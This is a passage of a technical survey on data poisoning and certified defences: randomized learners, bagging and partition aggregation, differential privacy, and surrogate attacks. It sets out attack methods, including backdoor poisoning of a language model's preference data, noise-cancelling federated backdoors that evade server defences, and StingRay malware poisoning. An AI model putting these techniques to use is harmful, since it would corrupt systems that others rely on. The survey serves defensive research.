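For a set of rules with VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues found that the optimal excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The randomized learner that achieves it works as follows:

1. It draws a random subsample of about √(d/η) examples from one half of the training set.
2. It makes a list with one rule for every way in which the rules can label that subsample. This reduces an infinite set of rules to a finite list that almost certainly contains a rule close to the best one.
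3. It measures the error rate L of each listed rule on the other half of the data and selects a rule at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tL).

The number t sets how strongly the learner prefers accurate rules. For a list of m rules, the paper uses t = √(ln m/η). With 100 rules and η = 0.01%, t is about 215, so a rule whose error rate is one percentage point higher is about nine times less likely to be selected. The attacker can change each rule's measured error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, which changes its chance of selection by a factor of at most 1.044. The method is the exponential mechanism from differential privacy.

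The subsample in the first step is small enough that it probably contains no poison, but subsampling alone would not be enough in general. In the coin problem, it usually takes about √k changes to flip the majority in a subsample of k tosses, but an ordinary learner trained on a small subsample might change its prediction after only a few changes.

The guarantee is much weaker than the coin example suggests. The proved upper bound on the error is 36√(dη) ln(e/(dη)), which is less than 100% only if dη is below about four in a million. The result shows how the error grows with η and d, but not that this learner would protect a real spam filter.

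### Publishing the random choice

The coin learner can randomize its guess by drawing a threshold T between 0.4 and 0.6 and guessing heads if the share of heads is at least T. Suppose it publishes T before the attacker acts. With T fixed, the learner is deterministic, so it might seem as easy to beat as the majority vote.

However, the attacker can change the guess only if T lies within 0.01 of the share of heads in the clean data. That happens 10% of the time, because this range has width 0.02 and T could fall anywhere in a range of width 0.2. In those cases, he makes the learner wrong every time. In the other 90%, he cannot affect the guess, which is wrong half the time as usual. The overall error is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%, the same as before.

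Publishing T does not raise the average error. It does let the attacker know whether his attack will work, so he can avoid the effort and the risk of detection when it won't.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that, for any two-class problem and any learner with private randomness, there is another learner that does at least as well even when attackers see its random choices. The new learner computes the probability p that the original would label the test case 1, draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and predicts 1 if r is at most p. If the true label is 1, the attacker wants to make p as small as possible. Knowing r tells him whether he can make p small enough to cause an error, but it doesn't change which poisoned training set is best.

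Mathematicians call this a coupling, because the same random number determines the prediction for every possible training set. A learner without this coupling can be much weaker. If it published a separate random number for every possible sequence of tosses, the attacker could search the vast number of sequences within his budget for one that produced the wrong prediction, and he would almost always find one.

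The theorem assumes that the data distribution and the test case do not depend on the published number. Without this assumption, the coin learner fails. If T is 0.47 and the attacker can then choose a coin that lands heads 47% of the time, the share of heads will usually be within 0.01 of T, and he wins about 98% of the time. Choosing the test case can have the same effect. A spammer who sees r could write many versions of an advertisement and send one for which p is close to r.

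A defender can prevent this by drawing a new r for each message after it arrives, so there is nothing to leak while the attacker is preparing. But then a spammer who sends the same advertisement many times gets a new chance with each copy.

### Why subsampling needs secrecy

Subsampling limits the attacker only if the learner's random choices stay secret. A coin learner could pick 100 of the 10,000 tosses at random and guess the side that came up more often among them. If the choice is private, the attacker can only lower the overall share of heads to about 0.49, and the learner is wrong about 58% of the time. If the attacker knows which 100 tosses the learner will use, he can change all of them.

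The coupling also repairs this learner, which then calculates the probability that a random subsample of 100 would have a majority of heads and compares it with a single published number.

| How the learner guesses | Error if its random choices are private | Error if they are public |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 10,000 tosses (no random choices) | 98% | 98% |
| Random threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 | 55% | 55% |
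| Majority of 100 random tosses | 58% | 100% |
| Probability of a majority in 100 random tosses, compared with one random number | 58% | 58% |

The repair requires more computation because the learner needs the probability over all possible subsamples, whereas the original learner uses only one. A formula gives this probability for a coin, but for most models the defender would have to estimate it by training on many subsamples. The proof does not cover an attacker who also knows which subsamples the defender used for the estimate.

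Gao and colleagues proved results for both kinds of attacker when the poisoned fraction shrinks as the training set grows. Against an attacker who doesn't know the random choices, the learner only needs to train on one subsample of √(n/b) examples, where b is the number of examples the attacker can replace. With a million training examples and b = 100, the subsample has 100 examples, and the chance that it contains any poison is at most 1%.

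If the attacker knows the random choices, the learner can split the data into √(nb) blocks, train a model on each, and take a vote. That gives 10,000 blocks of 100 examples, and the attacker can affect at most 100 blocks, again 1%. Giving up secrecy means training 10,000 models instead of one. Unlike the single subsample, the vote also comes with a certificate for each prediction, which gives a number of training examples that an attacker can change without changing that prediction.

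### Bagging: certificates from random subsamples

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) showed how to calculate such a certificate for bagging, in which models trained on random subsamples vote on the label. Each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from a training set of n. For a given test case, let p₁ be the probability that such a model predicts the most common label, and p₂ the probability that it predicts the runner-up.

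If the attacker changes r examples, a subsample avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^k. The poison can therefore lower p₁ and raise p₂ by at most 1 − (1 − r/n)^k each. The prediction cannot change as long as

2(1 − (1 − r/n)^k) < p₁ − p₂.

For a training set of 60,000 examples with p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, this certifies the prediction against 357 changed examples if k is 100 and 35 if k is 1,000. Smaller subsamples give larger certificates but less accurate models. Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about how the models learn.

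Training a model on every possible subsample is infeasible, so they trained 1,000 models and used their votes to estimate bounds on p₁ and p₂. With the default settings, the probability that one or more certificates are wrong is at most 0.1%. On MNIST, with k = 100, the method classified 91.1% of the test images correctly and certified that 100 poisoned training examples could not change those predictions.

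The certificates are valid for the vote over all possible subsamples, and the 1,000 models stand in for that vote only if the attacker doesn't know which subsamples they use. Suppose the attacker has to reach 45% of the models. Each training example appears in 1.7 of the 1,000 subsamples on average, but by chance about 100 examples appear in seven or more. An attacker who knew the subsamples could target these examples and change only about 80 of them, instead of about 357 examples. The defender can prevent this by drawing the subsamples after data collection ends.

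Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, removed the unevenness with hash bagging, which replaces the random draws with a deterministic rule that limits how many models any one example can influence. They also calculated how many predictions an attacker can change with the same poison, whereas an ordinary certificate covers each prediction separately.

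### Partition aggregation: certificates with nothing to hide

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a defence of the same name that requires no secret. It assigns every training example to one of k partitions with a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example. For images, the defence adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder. It then trains one model on each partition and takes a vote among the models. Even the random seed for training each model is public, because it is the number of the partition.

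Adding or removing an example changes only one partition, so it changes at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so the certificate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. If 900 of 1,200 models vote for one label and 200 for the runner-up, the prediction can withstand about 350 additions or removals. Altering an example counts as two changes, since it removes the old version and adds a new one. Unlike the bagging certificate, this one is exact and has no chance of being wrong.

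An attacker who knows the hash function can adjust the pixels of each poisoned image to put it in a partition of his choice. The certificate already allows for this, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping the function secret. Secrecy would still help somewhat. If one poisoned image is enough to control a model, an attacker who can choose the partitions needs about 350 images in this example. One who can't would need about 550, or 1.6 times as many, because some would land in partitions that he had already reached or whose models already voted as he wanted. (This estimate is not in the paper.)

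The main limitation is that each model trains on little data. On MNIST, at least half of the test images were certified against more than 500 added or removed images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small colour photographs, the figure was nine. If the attacker can only change labels, the models can share the unlabelled images, and the figures rise to more than 600 changed labels on MNIST and more than 300 on CIFAR-10.

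### Recent extensions

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces an extension, Finite Aggregation, that improves the certificates by using each example in several models according to a fixed scheme. There may be little room for further improvement without assumptions about the models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task requires at least n clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N examples can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If that is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

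Certificates can be larger if they account for how robust each model is. The original certificate assumes that a single poisoned example can flip a model's vote, but a robust model might withstand several. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can tolerate and combines the results. With robust models, a few large partitions gave stronger guarantees than many small ones, and larger partitions also give each model more training data. The exact calculation works only for label changes and sufficiently wide neural networks.

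*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of connected records, such as users of a social platform, where the examples are not independent. The guarantee still holds if changing one item cannot move any other item to a different partition.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partitioning to language models and also tests it against an actual attack. The attacker manipulated 10% of the data that teaches a model which answers people prefer, in order to push a particular subject into its output. At the higher of two randomness settings, the attack on OLMo-1B, a small open model, had these success rates:

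| Subject | Single model | Vote of 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 15.7% | 0% |
| Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 37.1% | 3.0% |

If the poison was spread across the data, it probably reached all 20 partitions, and a certificate based on counting clean partitions would guarantee nothing. The vote still blocked most of the attack, which supports the paper's claim that its certificates understate the protection against realistic attackers. However, this attack was not designed to defeat a vote, and an attack designed to do so might be more effective.

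## Does differential privacy protect a learner from poisoned data?

Chornomaz and colleagues choose a rule at random using the exponential mechanism, which comes from research on differential privacy. That research aims to let organisations publish statistics or models without revealing much about any one person in the data. A differentially private learner limits how much a single record can change its output. The limit also applies to a record that an attacker has planted, so the learner has some protection against poisoning even if its owner didn't intend it.

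### From one record to k records

A private learner makes random choices, so the same training set can produce different models. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models, such as all the spam filters that let a particular advertisement through. The learner M is ε-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every choice of D, D′ and S. With ε = 0.1, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1.11. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.72, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. Many practical methods satisfy a weaker condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

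Changing k records amounts to changing one record k times, so the factor for k records is e^(kε). This property is called group privacy.

The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients smoke. One patient changes the count by at most 1. If the hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution centred at zero, with an average size of 1/ε, the published count is ε-differentially private. At ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10.

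For a trained model, output perturbation adds noise to the finished model, and objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that the learner minimises. Neural networks usually need DP-SGD, differentially private stochastic gradient descent. An ordinary network learns in many small steps. At each step, it takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to change the model to reduce the error on that example. DP-SGD makes two changes:

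1. It clips the gradients. Any gradient longer than a set length C shrinks to length C.
2. It adds normally distributed noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the clipped gradients.

Without clipping, a single unusual example could have a gradient too large for the noise to hide. Each training step loses some privacy, and the defender adds up these losses to find ε and δ for the whole run.

### What k poisoned records can achieve

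Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a limit on poisoning. Their attacker assigns a cost to every possible model, which is low if the model does what he wants. J(D) is the expected cost over the learner's random choices when it trains on D. If the cost is never negative and the attacker changes k records, the poisoned training set D̃ satisfies

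J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D).

The proof starts with the set of models whose cost to the attacker exceeds a, where a is any number. By the definition of differential privacy, changing one record reduces the probability that the learner produces a model in this set by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all a from zero upwards, so it also falls by at most that factor. Repeating the argument k times gives the bound.

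If an attacker poisons ten records, differential privacy guarantees that his cost stays at or above 37% of its original value when ε = 0.1, but only 0.0045% when ε = 1, which is almost no protection. To halve his cost, he must poison at least seven records at ε = 0.1 but may need only one at ε = 1.

The theorem also covers costs that are never positive, for which J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) J(D). This version gives a much better guarantee when the attack rarely succeeds by chance. Suppose an advertisement gets past a filter trained on clean data 1% of the time. If the attacker counts each success as −1, then J(D) = −0.01, and ten records at ε = 0.1 raise his success rate to at most 2.7%. Counting each failure as +1 and using the first version would only limit it to 64%. Taking the better of the two limits gives these maximum success rates:

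| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, Ma and colleagues need the cost to have a maximum, C̄. Otherwise the rare models that δ leaves unprotected could account for most of the expected cost. For non-negative costs the bound becomes

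J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε)(J(D) + c) − c, where c = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. An attacker with enough records might therefore reduce his cost to zero, which the original bound rules out. The difference is small in practice. If J(D) and C̄ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, ten records still leave at least 37% of the cost. The guarantee disappears at 93 records, but without δ it would be only 0.009% by then.

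The bound depends on the number of poisoned records, k, not their share of the training set. A defender who expects a fraction η of n records to be poisoned needs an ε of about 1/(ηn) to keep kε at 1. For the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, this means adding noise with an average size of 1/(εn), or about η, which is also the furthest the attacker could move the average. Adding this much noise is a good trade when ten records in a million are poisoned, but a poor one when 10% are.

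### Attacks on private learners

To test how much protection remains in practice, Ma and colleagues attacked learners that use output or objective perturbation. Their attacker knows the whole training set, the learner and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the learner will draw. The attacker chooses k records and adjusts them in small steps, using random draws of noise to estimate which changes will bring him closer to his goal on average. The version that was usually most effective first solved an easier problem, in which the attacker could alter every record, and then chose the k records that had changed most.

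In one test, with 317 artificial points and ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to make the learner produce a particular model. Ma and colleagues scored the attack by half the squared distance between the learned model and this target, so a lower score meant a more successful attack. The score was 3.43 when the attacker altered ten points and 1.20 when he altered all 317, though the theorem would allow a score of practically zero in the second case. They could not tell whether the theorem is too pessimistic or a better attack exists. With 100 altered points, the attack came closer to the theoretical limit as they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

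A second test used medical records of 310 orthopaedic patients. The attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal spines as normal. At ε = 0.1, altering up to 100 records was enough to make the model favour the false label, on average, with either type of noise. In a third test, on 1,598 red wines at ε = 1, altering 100 records (6.3%) substantially raised the predicted quality of a poor wine. These successful attacks are consistent with the theorem, because it offers no real protection at these budgets.

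### Is a private learner safer than an ordinary one?

The theorem compares a private learner trained on clean data with the same learner trained on poisoned data. A defender deciding whether to use private training instead needs to compare a private learner with an ordinary one. Oprea and Jagielski (2021) made that comparison in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* and found that the private learner often did worse.

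They trained models to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. For each of 100 target images, the attacker replaced five training examples with copies of the target that had the wrong label. Their vulnerability score is 0 if the defended model does as well on the target as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it does as badly as an ordinary model trained on the poisoned data. With objective perturbation, the scores were far above 1:

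| ε | Median vulnerability score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.3 | 91.4% |
| 1 | 16.5 | 94.9% |
| 2 | 9.2 | 97.2% |

The ordinary model's accuracy was 100%. These scores include the errors that the noise causes by itself, and they divide by the damage to the ordinary model, which was small because the attack was weak. They therefore don't mean that the poison moved the private model 27 times as far. Still, for someone whose image the model misreads, it doesn't matter whether noise or poison caused the error. The noise also did the most harm to the images that were easiest to poison. The correlation between a private model's accuracy on an image and the error that poisoning caused on that image was −0.83.

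Oprea and Jagielski then tried clipping without noise, which gives no privacy guarantee. With a clipping length of 0.2, the median score was 0.24, and accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.7%. The clipped model did better than the ordinary one in 60% of cases. Clipping at 0.05 raised the median score to 5.67 and reduced accuracy to 88%. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that clipping, rather than differential privacy, explains much of the success others had reported.

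Those earlier results came mainly from Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They observed that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones and to pull the model in a different direction. DP-SGD counteracts both effects, so they tested it as a defence. They chose its settings without regard to privacy, and many of those settings gave no meaningful privacy guarantee.

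In their main targeted attack, the attacker knows the model completely and adds one training example with a correct label and no visible sign of tampering. The attack succeeds if the model misclassifies a chosen target after the owner retrains it.

| Task | Defence | Attacks that succeed | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | None | 46.6% | – |
| Shopping records | Clipping | 9.3% | under 10% |
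| CIFAR-10 photographs | None | 50% | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Clipping | 21% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Clipping and noise | 21% | 15% |

On the photographs, combining noise with clipping preserved more accuracy than relying on very severe clipping.

An attacker who can add several examples can overcome clipping, because their short gradients add up to a long one. On the shopping records, such attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping length that Hong and colleagues tried, although severe clipping raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise reduced the success rate to 7% and raised the number needed to 27.5, but it also cut the model's accuracy by 75%.

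DP-SGD also had mixed results against attacks on overall accuracy. When the training set contained 40 randomly mislabelled images for every 100 clean ones, clipping reduced the loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, but adding noise increased it. A more sophisticated attack caused a loss of 17.8% without a defence and 21.7% with clipping. Its 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of three images. Hong and colleagues call these examples unrealistic, and a defender could remove them by deleting duplicates.

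The loss of accuracy that comes with protection has varied among large networks. *Witches' Brew* (2020) found that pushing an attack's success rate below 15% on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy by over 20%. *Amulet* (2025) reports a better result for a language model with three billion parameters. DP-SGD at ε = 1, a meaningful level of privacy, suppressed a backdoor when the training set contained few poisoned examples, and it reduced accuracy by less than eight percentage points. A smaller ε suppressed more of the attack at every number of poisoned examples where the defence had any effect.

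*Amulet* notes that this pattern agrees with group privacy. But if a backdoor would appear by chance 1% of the time, the formal guarantee at ε = 1 is almost useless beyond four poisoned examples. Any protection against more than four must come from how clipping and noise affect training, or from the weakness of the particular attack.

### Certificates from private training

Part of the gap between guarantee and experiment comes from loose calculations. A single pair of ε and δ describes a learner's privacy incompletely, because the same learner satisfies the definition for many pairs. Group privacy then assumes the worst case for each of the k changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the whole curve of the smallest possible δ for each ε. It also directly calculates the effect of adding and removing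 given numbers of records.

The defender trains many private models and takes a vote, which gives a certificate for each prediction, as in bagging. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch contained about 128 of 50,000 images, the noise was three times the clipping length, and training went through the data eight times. If 90% of the models agree on a label, a rough calculation with these settings, which is not in the paper, certifies that label against about 25 added or removed images. The usual summary of the same training run, an ε of about 0.16 with δ = 0.00001, would certify it against only ten.

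The experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the certificate does not cover poison in that data. Training many private models also takes a lot of computation, and the privacy noise can still lower accuracy.

The same mathematics applies to partition aggregation. If a defender trains one model on each of N partitions and picks a model at random, an attacker who adds or removes R records changes the chosen model with probability at most R/N. This gives differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = R/N without adding noise to the training.

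A learner can also add noise to the data. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, the learner draws a random subsample and then adds noise to its features and labels. The certificates account for both how many records the attacker alters and how far he alters each one. This helps against an attacker who can change many images slightly but cannot replace them.

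### What has to stay secret

As Deng and colleagues pointed out, this protection does not depend on hiding the training set. It holds even if the attacker chooses the entire initial training set, because the definition covers every possible pair of neighbouring datasets. The bound then applies to any further changes he makes, so it is the same for data-oblivious and data-aware attackers. The learner hides each record's effect on the output, so that someone who studies the model cannot tell with confidence whether a particular record was in the training data.

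However, the noise must stay secret until the attacker has chosen the poison. Suppose a learner publishes the average of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, with Laplace noise for ε = 0.1. The noise has an average size of 0.01. An attacker who can change ten answers wants the third decimal place to be a 7. If he doesn't know the noise, he succeeds about 10% of the time whatever he does, and the theorem limits him to 27%. If he sees the noise first, he can raise or lower the average in steps of 0.001 until the digit is a 7, which takes at most nine changed answers.

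In the terms of the previous section, differential privacy requires private randomness but no private data. The randomness is easy to keep secret if the learner draws the noise after collecting the data, but much harder if the people who supply the data also supply the noise.

### When users add the noise themselves

Under local differential privacy, users randomize their own data before sending it, so they don't have to trust the organisation that collects it. Cheu, Smith and Ullman, and separately Cao, Jia and Gong, studied how this randomization makes manipulation easier.

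The simplest method is randomized response. Suppose a company asks a million people a yes-or-no question, and the true answer is "yes" for 20% of them. With ε = 0.1, each person's device sends the true answer with probability 52.5% and the opposite answer with probability 47.5%. The company knows these probabilities, so it can estimate the true share q from the share r of "yes" reports:

q = (r − 0.475)/0.05.

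Dividing by 0.05 removes the effect of the noise, but it also magnifies every report. One "yes" report raises the estimated number of "yes" answers by about 10.5, and one "no" report lowers it by about 9.5. For honest users, these changes nearly cancel out.

Now suppose an attacker controls 1% of the devices and always sends "yes" without randomizing. The estimates, ignoring random error, are as follows:

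| Method | Estimated share of "yes" |
|---|---|
| No privacy | 20.8% |
| Randomized response, ε = 1 | 21.4% |
| Randomized response, ε = 0.1 | 30.3% |

Stronger privacy makes this attack more powerful only because the attacker's devices skip the noise. If the company collected the true answers and added the noise itself, ε = 0.1 would require an error of only about ten people in a million, and the attacker could raise the estimate to about 20.8%, the same as without privacy. He would also get only 20.8% if his devices followed the protocol and randomized a false "yes".

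Ma and colleagues' bound does not prevent this because it concerns changes to the data before the learner adds noise. Here, the attacker changes the reports after the point where the noise should have gone in. Beyond simple surveys, *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) cites attacks on local methods for estimating means and variances, finding items that often occur together, and analysing graphs.

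In federated learning, the noise that participants add for privacy can also help an attacker hide. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies participants who apply DP-SGD on their own devices and send the results to a central server. Malicious participants who apply DP-SGD as required weaken their own backdoor, but the noise also makes their updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. If they leave out the noise, the backdoor is stronger but easier for the server's defences to detect.

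Li and colleagues designed an attack that avoids this trade-off. The malicious participants coordinate their noise so that each update looks like an honest, noisy one, but the noise cancels when the server combines the updates. In the simplest case, one participant adds a random pattern to the poisoned update and another subtracts the same pattern. Across four image and text datasets, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences at a moderate level of privacy. Some of the countermeasures they tried were partly effective, but all reduced either the model's usefulness or the participants' privacy.

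## How well do attackers do with substitute data and partial knowledge?

Few real attackers resemble Deng and colleagues' data-oblivious attacker, who knows the exact data distribution but has not seen the training sample. A malware author, for example, may have thousands of apps similar to those in a detector's training set and know some of the properties the detector checks, but have to guess the algorithm. Experiments can measure how much worse such an attacker does than one who knows everything, and so how much hiding each piece of information helps the defender.

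### Surrogates and transferability

An attacker who cannot see the real learner can build a surrogate, which is a substitute dataset or model. He collects data of the same kind, trains a model on it, and adjusts the poison until it has the desired effect on that model. Then he sends the poison to the real learner. The attack is said to transfer if it works there too. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed the attacker had the real training data. They called this generally unrealistic, but pointed out that a real attacker could use a surrogate training set from the same distribution.

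Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer depends on. Their attacker starts with an ordinary example and changes it in small steps. Let g be the gradient of the real model's error with respect to that example. It points in the direction of change that raises the error fastest, and its length ‖g‖ measures how fast the error rises. The attacker cannot calculate g, so he follows the surrogate's gradient instead. If he changes the example by a small distance r, the real model's error rises by about

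r‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full knowledge has θ = 0. At 37 degrees, a surrogate gives him 80% of the damage he could have done with full knowledge, at 60 degrees half, and at 90 degrees nothing.

In this formula, secrecy affects only the angle. The length ‖g‖ is a property of the real model, and the defender can shorten it with stronger regularization even if the attacker knows everything.

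Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on models that told handwritten 8s from 9s and models that recognised one person among photographs of six people. The digit models trained on 500 images, to which the attacker added up to 125 poisoned ones, or 20% of the total. The face models trained on 300 photographs. The attacker wanted to cause as many errors as possible. He knew the features but not the training data or the type of model, which he could not query. He prepared the poison on one of eight surrogates, which covered four types of model, each with weak and strong regularization.

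Poison generally transferred best from surrogates whose level of regularization matched the real model's. The angle between the two models' gradients also predicted how much damage the attacker would do compared with a full-knowledge attack. Hiding the model did not always reduce the damage. In some cases the attacker did more damage with a surrogate than with the real model, because the surrogate's error changed more smoothly, which made better poison easier to find.

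Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were quite robust to the transferred poison. Neural networks were also quite robust when the surrogate was a strongly regularized linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit odd examples without changing their predictions for the rest. But none of the surrogates was a forest or a neural network, so it is unclear how much of the robustness came from the models themselves and how much from the mismatch between surrogate and target.

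The attack by Xiao and colleagues on PDF malware detectors also transferred successfully, doing about equally well with substitute files and with the real ones. Their limited-knowledge attacker still knew all 114 features and the selection algorithm, so the experiment measured only the value of hiding the data.

### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, varied one kind of ignorance at a time. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by four things:

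- Features: which of the learner's features he knows.
- Algorithm: what he knows about the learning algorithm and its settings.
- Instances: which training examples he has.
- Leverage: which features he can change.

StingRay is a poisoning attack designed to compare attackers. Suppose the attacker wants a detector to accept a particular malicious app. He picks a harmless app that resembles it, copies a few of the malicious app's features into the harmless one, and adds the result to his surrogate model's training set. He repeats this until the surrogate accepts the malicious app or his budget runs out. If the surrogate still rejects it, he calls off the attack.

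The attacker does not need to control the labels, because the altered apps usually still look harmless. Suciu and colleagues altered 11,847 harmless apps this way and submitted them to VirusTotal, which runs many virus scanners, and 89% passed as harmless.

In their main test, Suciu and colleagues attacked Drebin, a linear malware detector that classifies Android apps using 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions they request and the web addresses they contain. The data contained 123,453 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. For each type of attacker, they ran 1,717 attacks, each using up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the surrogate, the share that succeeded against the real detector, and the share that would have succeeded against the real detector if the attacker had never called off an attack.

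| What the attacker lacks | Fools the surrogate | Fools the detector | Fools the detector if he launches every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The detector's settings | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| The training algorithm | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| 90% of the training set | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| The whole training set (he has 8,514 other apps) | 53% | 21% | 24% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
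| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |

Hiding the features weakened the attacks most, followed by hiding the training data and then the algorithm. Each row covers 1,717 attacks, so chance accounts for only a percentage point or two.

When the settings were hidden, the attacker's success rate fell from 50% to 35%, mostly because he called off attacks that would have worked. If he had launched every attack, he would have succeeded 48% of the time. Hiding the settings therefore protects only against an attacker who is unwilling to waste poison, perhaps because each attempt costs money or risks exposure.

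In the two rows on training data, an attacker with a tenth of the real training set succeeded 27% of the time, and one with an equally large sample of other apps succeeded 21% of the time. Most of the loss therefore came from having too little data, which an attacker can remedy by collecting more. Only about six percentage points came from having the wrong apps. Suciu and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to how StingRay makes poisoned apps. Each is a slightly altered copy of a harmless app, and it has more effect if the original is also in the training set.

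### Why missing features hurt the attacker

Drebin gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features an app contains. The attacker puts the malicious app's features into harmless apps, which makes the detector learn lower weights for those features. He cannot do this deliberately for features he doesn't know about, and their weights can keep the total high enough for the detector to reject the app.

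The attacker also stops too soon. His surrogate lacks the hidden features, so it is easily fooled, and he concludes that the poison is ready. With full knowledge, successful attacks used an average of only 77 poisoned apps out of the 425 allowed. An attacker who suspected that he was missing features could keep adding poison after fooling his surrogate. Suciu and colleagues did not test this strategy, so the 3% and 12% in the table may understate what a more cautious attacker could achieve.

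An attacker who doesn't know a feature usually can't copy it either, so these figures combine the effects of limited knowledge and limited control. Another test helps to separate the two. The attacker knew everything but could change only the features listed in an app's manifest (the file that declares its components and permissions), which make up about 40% of all features. This attacker succeeded 32% of the time, while the attacker who knew 60% of the features, and so could have copied more of them, succeeded only 12% of the time. Limited control alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in success, although the two attackers could change different sets of features and some features matter more than others.

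### An image classifier that secrecy did not protect

The same study found almost no benefit from secrecy for a neural network that classifies the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The attacker wanted the network to mislabel 100 target images, for example by labelling a dog as a cat, and could use up to 64 poisoned images for each target.

| What the attacker lacks | Attacks that fool the network |
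|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| The outer 39% of the pixels | 63% |
| The outer 66% of the pixels | 71% |
| The number of layers | 65% |
| The width of the layers | 67% |
| 30% of the training set | 68% |
| 20% of the training set (he has some other images instead) | 69% |

With 100 targets, chance can easily move a success rate of about 70% by five percentage points, so none of these differences is clear evidence that secrecy helped.

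The image test was easier for the attacker than the malware test. The attacker always had at least 70% of the real training set, whereas the malware author had a tenth or none of it in the tests of hidden data. Hiding the edge of a photograph is also a weaker test of secrecy than hiding random features would be, since the subject is usually in the middle. Finally, the network had finished its ordinary training before it received the poison in a few further updates, and in some settings an update contained only poison. An attacker whose 64 images were scattered among 50,000 others from the start would probably have had more difficulty.

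Secrecy did help against evasion in a test on handwritten digits, where hiding the outer 32% of the pixels reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 3%. This fits the 2006 taxonomy, which recommended information hiding only against exploratory attacks, although the tests on digits and photographs used different networks.

The number of features may also explain part of the contrast between malware and images. In Deng and colleagues' theorem, seeing the training set helps the attacker because there are so many features to search. Hiding the training data made a difference with Drebin, which has more than half a million features. Hiding all or part of the data had little effect with the PDF detectors, which had 114 features, or with the photographs, which have 3,072 colour values, most of them similar to their neighbours. However, StingRay does not search for chance patterns as Deng and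 colleagues' attacker does, so the theorem only suggests a possible explanation for these results.

### Making up for ignorance with more poison

The malware author needs to get one particular app past the detector. Attackers with other aims can often make up for missing knowledge with a larger or longer attack.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe what an attacker on SpamBayes knows as a list of probabilities, one for each word that might appear in the victim's next legitimate email. In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The attacker therefore loses nothing by including more words. If he knows nothing, his best attack is to include every word there is. If he knows the exact text of the email he wants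 to block, that email's words alone work just as well.

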